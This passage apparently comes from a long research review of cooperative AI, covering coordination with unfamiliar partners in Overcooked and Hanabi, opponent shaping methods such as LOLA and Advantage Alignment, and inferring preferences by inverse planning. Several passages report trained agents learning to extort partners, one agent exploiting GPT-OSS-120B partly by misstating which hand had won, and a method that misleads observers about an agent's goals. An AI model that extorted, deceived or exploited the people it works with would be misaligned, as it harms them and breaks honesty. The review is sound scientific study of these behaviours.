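Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen without getting in each other's way, became the other main test. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Their agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves, but drastically worse with a model that imitated people. The researchers recommended recording human play, training a model to imitate it, and training the agent with that model as its partner.

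Fictitious Co-Play doesn't need recordings of human play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 copies, which no longer learned. The separate training runs supply different conventions, and the earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners. Without the earlier copies, the agent's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner acting at random.

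In an online trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute cooking games with agents trained by various methods. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average, ahead of teams whose agent had trained with a model that imitated human players, and people preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, this agent used both about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some agents moved around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved.

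The trial is fairly closely connected to the agenda, since two of its authors, McKee and Hughes, had co-written it. But the problem and the test game came from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, and Other-Play appeared some months before the agenda.

Fictitious Co-Play assumes that the partner wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every practice partner cooks onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. Adding more partners of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them would want tomatoes. Researchers can also train partners to differ, as in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which rewards new partners for being incompatible with earlier ones. The resulting agent was the only one in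 its user study to beat participants' average score with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely statistically significant.

Strouse and colleagues had called diverse practice partners the crux of the problem. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead trained the agent only with a copy of itself and varied the kitchen layout, using a generator that can produce more than 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. Training this way favours habits that work in any layout, because a habit such as "I go up and you go down" works in one layout but not in the next.

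Training on varied environments was first tested in a game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must finish on different target squares. Self-play agents clashed with new partners. A Fictitious Co-Play agent handled new partners but failed when the squares moved. The agent trained on varied grids scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid it had never seen, where a perfect response would score 0.955. In Overcooked, agents trained this way outscored population-trained agents when playing with people, and participants rated them above every alternative as partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates variety within a single kitchen by making parts of the game off limits during training, and also reports strong results with people.

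### Language models as partners

Human trials are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate people in about 148,000 online games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting from human style. Entrants get 1,000 games with these proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63 per cent of the time. The organisers have yet to test the proxies with real people.

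Off-Belief Learning led the first two-player leaderboard with 21.04 points, without using any human data. Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.01 and Other-Play 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 9.91 when its instructions included human players' conventions and 5.43 when they didn't. An agent that had practised with an imitation of the whole human dataset scored 22.59, almost as much as two proxies score when they play together, but one that had practised with an imitation based on the 1,858 published two-player games scored only 19.41. Training on the partners' past play therefore beat Off-Belief Learning's assumptions only when the sample was large.

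*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. The best, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so these scores are higher than they would be under the standard rules. When the models had to track what each player knew, instead of receiving it from the game software, o3 lost about 1.2 points and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. Adding one Grok-3-mini to a team of weaker o4-minis raised the score, whereas an unfamiliar partner sharply lowers the scores of self-play agents. That was the only mix of models tested, and newer models have since replaced all the models in the study.

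Two papers from November 2026, which have two authors in common, seem to disagree about newer models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the hidden pet game. Gemini 3 Pro's response described any meaning of the light as arbitrary, but then treated "on" as naturally meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean "dog". Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, even though the copies didn't agree on what the light meant. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine small games tested.

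In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test drafts only against themselves, and once play began the program ran without them. In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, some layouts require partners to agree on a convention during play. On one of these, self-play agents scored 194 with themselves and −30 in cross-play, while programs by Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. The coding agents had the best cross-play scores on all six layouts, and programs by different models also worked together. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play over only 25 games, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people under the same conditions.

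Newer models explain only part of the difference. Hayler and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the pet game, and it removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Yet the same model's programs beat every earlier method on Overcooked V2. Chirra and colleagues found that repeatedly testing and revising the code was essential for consistently good cross-play, whereas the code-writing models in the other study got a single attempt. The games also differ, since a program in a kitchen can detect unexpected behaviour from its partner and switch plans, but Bob gets only one guess. The models also had to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. When told to maximise their self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

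Memory of the test games probably isn't the main explanation. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, and coding agents also did well on two layouts invented for the study. The programs may instead share a general background, since models trained on much the same text are likely to default to the same solution. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a shared background when they coordinate with strangers.

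### Do these agents model the partner?

Most of the successful methods contain no separate model of the particular partner. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning fix their assumptions before the game starts. A Fictitious Co-Play agent has a memory and can react to what its partner does, but it is not trained to predict anything. Overcooked probably suits this approach, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen and there is little to infer about a partner carrying an onion towards a pot.

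Explicit modelling has still helped where researchers added it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups practice partners by behaviour and learns a response to each group. During play, the agent infers which group a new partner resembles and switches to the matching response. It coordinates better in Overcooked than earlier methods that learn a single response to everyone. A model should matter more when the partner is out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a hidden partner's location and habits from the agent's own history, and its agent had the highest average score in all three test environments. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids prediction by training agents to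 attend to the same conspicuous objects that a partner is likely to notice.

All of these agents meet Dafoe and colleagues' definition of understanding. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever implicitly and correctly predicts what any partner that reasons in the same way will do, and a cook that steps aside takes its partner's behaviour into account. But a policy that suits most partners shows only an understanding of partners in general. To test whether an agent understands its current partner, researchers need partners so different that no fixed policy suits them all.

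Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results come closest to such a test. One set of partners was the proxies from the ad hoc challenge. Another was the Will-Hanabi bot, a program by Hanabi enthusiasts that strictly follows a written set of human conventions. (Their scores for Off-Belief Learning come from a separate run and don't match the 2025 leaderboard.)

| Agent | Cross-play | With human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
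|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-Belief Learning does well with the human proxies but very badly with the bot, so its success with the proxies can't have come from working out what a particular partner means. The difference is much smaller for Fable 5.1's programs. This may be partly real adaptation, because the coding agents' programs model partners' responses and detect when a partner departs from a convention. Prior knowledge probably also contributes, since all four models could recall most of the human conventions when asked. The largest improvement with the bot came from giving the models the conventions in writing, so that they didn't have to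 infer anything from the bot's play. The network in the last row learned from self-play while also imitating the programs, and it did better with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

None of these games involved people, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the agents would coordinate well with humans. The most direct evidence from human players still comes from kitchen games.

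### When the stranger has other interests

When everyone shares the reward, a habit that suits most partners does little harm. In a mixed-motive game, a partner can exploit that habit, so it matters more who the partner is. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, tests agents in mixed-motive games as well as in purely cooperative and competitive ones. Leibo and Graepel, who co-wrote the agenda, helped build it. In Clean Up, one of its games, players eat apples that grow only while someone is cleaning a river, but cleaning earns no reward.

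The designers train a background population of agents for each game and keep it hidden from entrants, who train their own agents to play with each other. In the test, agents from both groups play together. Sometimes the entrant's agents are the majority, and sometimes only one or two of them play among strangers. In Clean Up, the background agents might always clean, never clean, or clean only if others do, so an entrant's agent has to tell these kinds of partners apart or find a policy that does reasonably well with all of them.

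A 2023 contest funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation used four Melting Pot games, and several submissions beat the organisers' baselines. The score is the average reward of the entrant's agents alone, which measures how well they cope with strangers but not whether the strangers benefit. For example, an agent that joins a group of devoted cleaners can score well by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the others.

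A follow-up contest at NeurIPS in 2024 tested language-model agents in Concordia, DeepMind software in which agents describe their intended actions and another model, acting as game master, decides what happens. Entrants designed agents for situations such as haggling over a price, choosing a pub with friends, or deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers then tested these agents in unfamiliar situations with characters they hadn't met, again scoring the rewards of the entrants' agents. They found that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when success depended on persuading others or enforcing a norm. Both require an agent to change what its partner will do next, which a policy that only copes with any partner doesn't do.

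## Does anticipating how others learn lead to cooperation?

A partner that is still learning changes in response to how an agent treats it. A learning-aware agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It might help start cooperation, because an agent that can influence a partner's learning could lead it out of mutual defection. The idea predates the Cooperative AI agenda by three years. It has produced cooperation in mixed-motive games, mostly between two players, and this cooperation often arose from attempts at exploitation.

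### Why independent learners defect

In a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more in that round by defecting, while the partner's cooperation raises the player's payoff by 2.

In a repeated game, a player can gain by cooperating if the partner reciprocates. Suppose cooperating now raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by *r*. The player gives up 1 now and expects to gain 2*r* later, so cooperating is worthwhile when *r* is above ½, or a slightly higher threshold if later rewards count for less. The value of *r* is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a partner that ignores the past.

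A naive learner adjusts its policy to earn more against its partner's current behaviour, as if that behaviour were fixed. Training usually starts from random policies, which seldom return cooperation strongly enough to make cooperating the better choice. If a policy depends only on the other player's last move, and each of its two probabilities of cooperating is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, *r* exceeds ½ only one time in eight. Both learners therefore tend to get a higher payoff by defecting. As each defects more regardless of what the other does, the other loses whatever reason it had to cooperate. They end up with 0 each when both could have had 1, and neither can do better by changing its policy alone. Sandholm and Crites observed this in 1996, and *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found the same with the gradient methods used in deep reinforcement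 learning.

### LOLA and the partner's next step

Under LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' remedy, an agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of the naive learner's objective, V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

- θ₁ is the agent's own policy, written as a list of numbers. Five are enough for a simple Prisoner's Dilemma player: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
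- θ₂ is the partner's policy in the same form.
- Δθ₂ is the small change that the agent expects the partner to make when it next learns. LOLA assumes a naive partner, so this is a step in the direction that most quickly raises the partner's own reward, given θ₁.
- V₁ is the total reward that the agent can expect once the partner has taken that step, with later rewards counting for less.

LOLA uses the fact that the partner's learning step depends on the agent's own policy. Its update has two parts. The first raises the agent's reward against the partner's current policy, as naive learning does. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how much the agent can bring about that change by altering its own. For example, if the agent starts to return cooperation more reliably, its reward may not rise at first, but cooperation becomes more rewarding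 for the partner, whose next step then moves towards cooperation.

In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners mostly defected, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average reward in a tournament of learning algorithms. One version estimated its partner's policy from the partner's moves instead of reading it directly, and it still learned to cooperate in a small grid game, so shaping can build on an ordinary opponent model.

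Predicting a partner's learning step isn't enough to produce cooperation. An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser predicted the step and learned the best reply to it, without trying to influence the step itself. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proves that a later algorithm, competitive gradient descent, extends the same approach. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection.

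### What LOLA got wrong

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) lists several faults in LOLA. LOLA requires the partner's learning rule and looks only a few steps ahead. It also assumes that every partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

In the Tandem game, each of two players picks a number and tries to minimise a loss, which is the square of the two numbers' sum minus twice the player's own number. Naive learners stop when the sum reaches 1, and if their numbers are equal, each has a loss of 0. A LOLA agent expects that if it raises its number, its partner will lower theirs. When both players expect this and assume a learning step of 0.1, the sum settles at about 1.31, and if their numbers are equal, each has a loss of about 0.41. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without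 allowing for the other's attempts to shape it.

An obvious fix is for a LOLA agent to assume that its partner is also a LOLA agent, which assumes the same of its own partner, and so on, but these chains of assumptions don't always converge. Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules, each based on correct assumptions about the other. These rules were still arrogant in the Tandem game, so LOLA's false assumption about its partner couldn't have been the only problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every algorithm they tested defected when it assumed that its partner learned in small steps. When the assumed steps were large, agents using the trained rules came close to the best joint payoff.

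Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, needs no model of the partner's learning rule. It treats a long series of games as one larger game. The agent chooses a policy and plays a full game, and the partner learns from that game before the agent chooses its next policy. By repeating the whole series many times, M-FOS learns which policies lead the partner to behave in ways that increase the agent's later rewards. It learned to exploit naive learners. Two M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate, but on a training schedule that began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with another M-FOS agent.

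### How extortion works

M-FOS had rediscovered extortion, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate player gets a fixed multiple of the partner's gain, yet the partner still does best by cooperating fully. With the payoffs above, one such strategy is a variant of tit-for-tat that always defects after the partner defects, but cooperates with probability 0.8 after the partner cooperates.

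Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per round, and the partner averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, the averages fall to 0.6 and 0.3. If it always defects, both get 0 in the long run. The extortioner's average is always twice the partner's, but a partner that simply wants more reward will cooperate every time. Returning fewer favours makes the terms harsher:

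| Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner's average | Average of a partner that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At 0.5, the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. The strategy also relies on a partner that gives in. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion and can lead the other player to behave more fairly.

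When two extortioners play each other, each returns only four-fifths of the other's cooperation, so cooperation shrinks every round and both end up with 0. But each has a partner with an *r* of 0.8, well above ½, so either would earn more by cooperating more, and they can escape this outcome if they keep learning.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), learning-aware agents, which take account of how others learn, first learned to extort naive learners, even when they began as pure defectors. When two of these extortioners then trained together, both became cooperative. Agents in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players also learned to cooperate. When every agent in the group was learning-aware from the start, they kept defecting, because they had no naive partners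 from whom to discover that their own behaviour affected what others learned.

This also helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates naive learning steps that start from its partner's actual policy. After one or two steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent's learning. After many steps, the simulated partner behaves like an ordinary naive learner, and the agent learns to extort it. In Meulemans and colleagues' tests, LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned little reward.

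COALA-PG corrects a fault in M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the current game when crediting a move. A partner usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel. One move in one game changes the partner's next policy only slightly, but that policy then affects every game in the batch. COALA-PG credits the move with its later effects on all of them. With the same neural network, agents trained by COALA-PG cooperated, while those trained by M-FOS defected.

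Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Clean Up, a Melting Pot game in which players clean a river so that apples grow. Players could "zap" each other, which temporarily froze the victim. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and zapped less than agents trained by earlier methods. They left more of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than when paired with agents trained by the other methods.

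### Cooperation without a built-in learning rule

These methods either specify how the partner learns or separate agents that learn quickly from agents that observe them over many games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does neither. Its agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above. Each agent was a small neural network that took the whole game so far as input and learned to maximise its own reward. Its partner was another learner in half its games and, in the rest, a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone.

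Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, A2C, which is a standard form of reinforcement learning, and Predictive Policy Improvement. The latter trains a network to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the agent towards moves that do well in the simulation. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods, over ten random seeds.

The researchers then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection. In one experiment, they removed the fixed strategies, so learners met only each other. In the other, they kept the mixture but identified the partner at the start of each game, giving the agent either a fixed partner's five probabilities or a marker showing that it faced another learner.

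Surprisingly, giving agents more knowledge of their partners made the outcome worse. An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the start has no need to adapt during the game, and if it doesn't adapt, its partner has nothing to influence. Once the learners can recognise each other, their games together become ordinary independent learning, which ends in defection. The experiment without fixed strategies is harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the games used to pretrain it with random moves.

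They traced the mechanism by separating it into stages.

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new strategy and find the best reply within a single game, without any change to its network. This is in-context learning, the same ability that lets a language model pick up a task from its prompt.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms.
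3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them together. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and further training strengthened the change until both cooperated.

Mixed training combines these stages. Fixed strategies force the agent to keep adapting, which exposes it to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion pushes both learners towards cooperation. Each agent fills both roles in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed group, behaving like a naive learner within a game and like a learning-aware agent over the course of training.

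The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Two extortioners trained this way moved towards cooperation at first but could later return to defection, depending on the random seed.

These agents meet the agenda's definition, since they infer what kind of partner they have and act accordingly. They also handle fixed strategies they haven't encountered before. But the learners that cooperated had trained together, so the result doesn't show that learners from separate training runs would cooperate when they first meet.

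### Larger games

LOLA requires a great deal of computation for large networks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced shaping to one extra term in an ordinary learning update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. The method replaces the agent's advantage at time *t*, A₁(*t*), with A₁(*t*) + βγ*S*A₂(*t*). A₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, and *S* is the sum of the agent's past advantages, with recent ones counting more. β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ discounts later rewards.

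Suppose the agent loses 0.3 by taking an action, its partner gains 1, and βγ is 1. If *S* is 0.5 because the interaction has gone well for the agent, the action scores −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 and training makes it more likely. If *S* is −0.5, the action scores −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to favour its partner when the interaction has gone well for the agent, and to withhold favours otherwise. Duque and colleagues derive this term by assuming that every agent learns to maximise its own reward and is exponentially more likely to choose actions from which it expects more reward. They prove that LOLA contains a similar term.

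Their largest test was Commons Harvest, a seven-player Melting Pot game in which apples regrow only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploitative baseline scores 1, the copies scored 1.63 and the best earlier methods scored 0.94. This is the clearest evidence that shaping can work with more than two players, though it comes from the best of ten training runs. The score also excludes the exploiters' results.

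*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the formula that sums the extra term over all the other players. Reciprocity is harder to target in a group, because a player that defects to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* makes the related point that one player among many has very limited control over the rest.

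The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually simple because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) ran LOLA on a game with competing norms as well. In such a game, each side can think that it is cooperating and the other is not, and retaliation may only prolong the dispute.

### Language models

Language models often start out cooperative, but *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. Open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy after such training on three two-player games.

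In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Each player averages 50 per round if the one with the winning hand always takes all the coins, and 27.5 if both always ask for all ten.

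Piche and colleagues trained three agents on this game, all from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The greedy agent learned to maximise its own reward, the cooperative agent to maximise the two players' total reward, and the third agent learned by Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
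| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agent gives up some joint reward in return for protection against greedy partners. It also exploits partners that cooperate unconditionally. To test its defences further, Piche and colleagues froze it and trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against it. The new agent learned to cooperate, because that was its best response. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to exploit the model, sometimes by misstating which hand had won.

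The training isn't dependable yet. Two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy behaviour. With the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Piche and colleagues cite the agenda as one of the works that identified open problems in mixed-motive settings, but their method derives from LOLA.

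Shaping can also leave the partner worse off than mutual defection would. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, on several repeated games. One copy, the naive learner, updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play affected its partner's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when both copies were naive learners, they ended up defecting and got 1 each per round. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10, which about doubled their joint reward. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a time while its partner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

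The same method produced cooperation when the shaper gained from it. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for hunting hare, while a shaper led its partner to hunt stag in every run, and both received an average payoff of 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not its partner's, so that the shaper earned most from mutual cooperation. Every pair learned to cooperate, and the partner's average payoff rose to 2.86.

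## Can machines infer what another agent wants?

LOLA predicts a partner's next learning step from the partner's payoffs, which LOLA's designers supply. With real partners, an agent isn't given the payoffs and has to infer what they want from what they do and say. The main methods for this are older than the Cooperative AI agenda. They work well when the partner wants help and acts fairly sensibly, but they generally assume that the partner's words and actions are sincere.

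### Why behaviour doesn't settle preferences

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A learner that finds the right reward function may do the task better than the person it observed, or do it somewhere that person has never been.

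It is difficult to infer what people want from what they do, because the explanation for their behaviour depends on how well they pursue their goals. For example, two people might each watch another episode every night instead of going to bed. One weighs tonight and tomorrow equally and still prefers the episode, while the other hates being tired but, when choosing, gives tomorrow only half the weight it should have.

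| | Pleasure tonight | Tiredness tomorrow | Value when choosing | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational viewer | 5 | −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Impatient viewer | 5 | −8 | 5 − 4 = 1 | −3 |

Both viewers watch, and would do so on any number of further nights. An assistant that automatically starts the next episode helps the first viewer and harms the second.

If a viewer sets a timer to switch the television off, impatience looks more likely, but only if we assume that people choose more wisely in advance than in the moment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour removes the need for some assumption of this kind. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour,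 because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

The usual response to this sort of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always picks the best one.
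- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst one.

Reversing both the goal and the planner in any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't even be used to tell what someone wants from its opposite. A pair that people would find reasonable has to spell out each bias and its strength, which probably makes it longer, though this is an argument and not a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

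This is a bigger problem for helping a person than for predicting them. The proof assumes the learner can already predict the person perfectly, and an agent that only needs to predict whether its partner will watch another episode can use either explanation. But the agenda's purpose is to improve joint welfare, and the difference between 2 and −3 matters a great deal for that.

The ambiguity can also lead to poor decisions when circumstances change. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies partners that respond differently when their opponent changes strategy. It finds that an agent may be unable to choose well even after unlimited observation, because the reward functions that still fit the evidence favour different choices. Choosing which interactions to observe helped in its experiments.

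Partners with conflicting interests may also misrepresent what they want, as the agenda warned, but inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes they don't. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, exploit this assumption to protect agents such as forest rangers, whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. Their algorithm takes some less rewarding routes so that an observer infers the wrong reward function. They also prove that an earlier method, which hides preferences by acting more randomly, fails against an observer who sees the full pattern of behaviour.

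### Bayesian inverse planning

One way to supply the missing assumption is to treat people as approximately rational. Cognitive scientists had built this into an account of how people read each other's goals by 2009, under the name Bayesian inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given what the person has done. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The calculation has four steps.

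1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability, P(goal), which is how likely it seemed beforehand.
2. For each goal, work out how someone who had it would plan, and so how likely they would be to take each action.
3. Multiply each goal's prior by the probability of the actions observed.
4. Divide each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a person stands midway between a mug and a book. At this hour they usually read, so the prior probability is 0.75 that they want the book and 0.25 that they want the mug. People don't always go straight to what they want, so assume each step is towards it with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2. The person takes a step towards the mug.

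- Mug: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- Book: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

The probability that they want the mug is now 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.84, and a third to 0.96.

The 0.8 can come from a standard formula for noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost). Here cost is the distance left to walk, and β measures how reliably the person picks the shorter route. A step the wrong way leaves the person two steps further from the goal than a step the right way, so if β is 0.69, the right step is about four times as likely (exp(2 × 0.69) ≈ 4).

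Assuming a different planner changes the answer. If people moved at random, the first step would leave the mug's probability at 0.25. If they tended to walk away from what they wanted, the same step would lower it to 0.08. Bayesian inverse planning is therefore still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It rests on one explicit normative assumption, and its conclusions are only as good as that assumption.

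### Joining the method to language models

People also say what they want, though seldom completely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from a person's actions and words. In the main test, a person on a grid is trying to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys or open doors. The person walks some way and then gives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

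For each gem, CLIPS works out a joint plan for the person and the robot. It then estimates how likely someone following that plan would be to walk as the person did and to give that instruction. For the instruction, a language model scores how probable the person's sentence is as a way of asking for a planned action, such as handing over a particular key. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the gems, so it can help before it is certain which one the person wants. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it opened the one that led to both likely gems.

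CLIPS doesn't use the robot's own past actions as evidence when inferring the person's goal. The joint plan includes a part for the robot, so if the robot had stood still and its inaction counted as evidence, CLIPS would infer that the person wants something that needs no help.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | |
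| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little, but they helped greatly to clarify the instruction. The 100 human participants judged the same problems. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, saw only the final picture and had no worked examples, and its score is weak evidence about current models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how quickly each assistant finished the task. In this test, the partner was a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also had to consider every possible goal in turn, and it couldn't ask questions.

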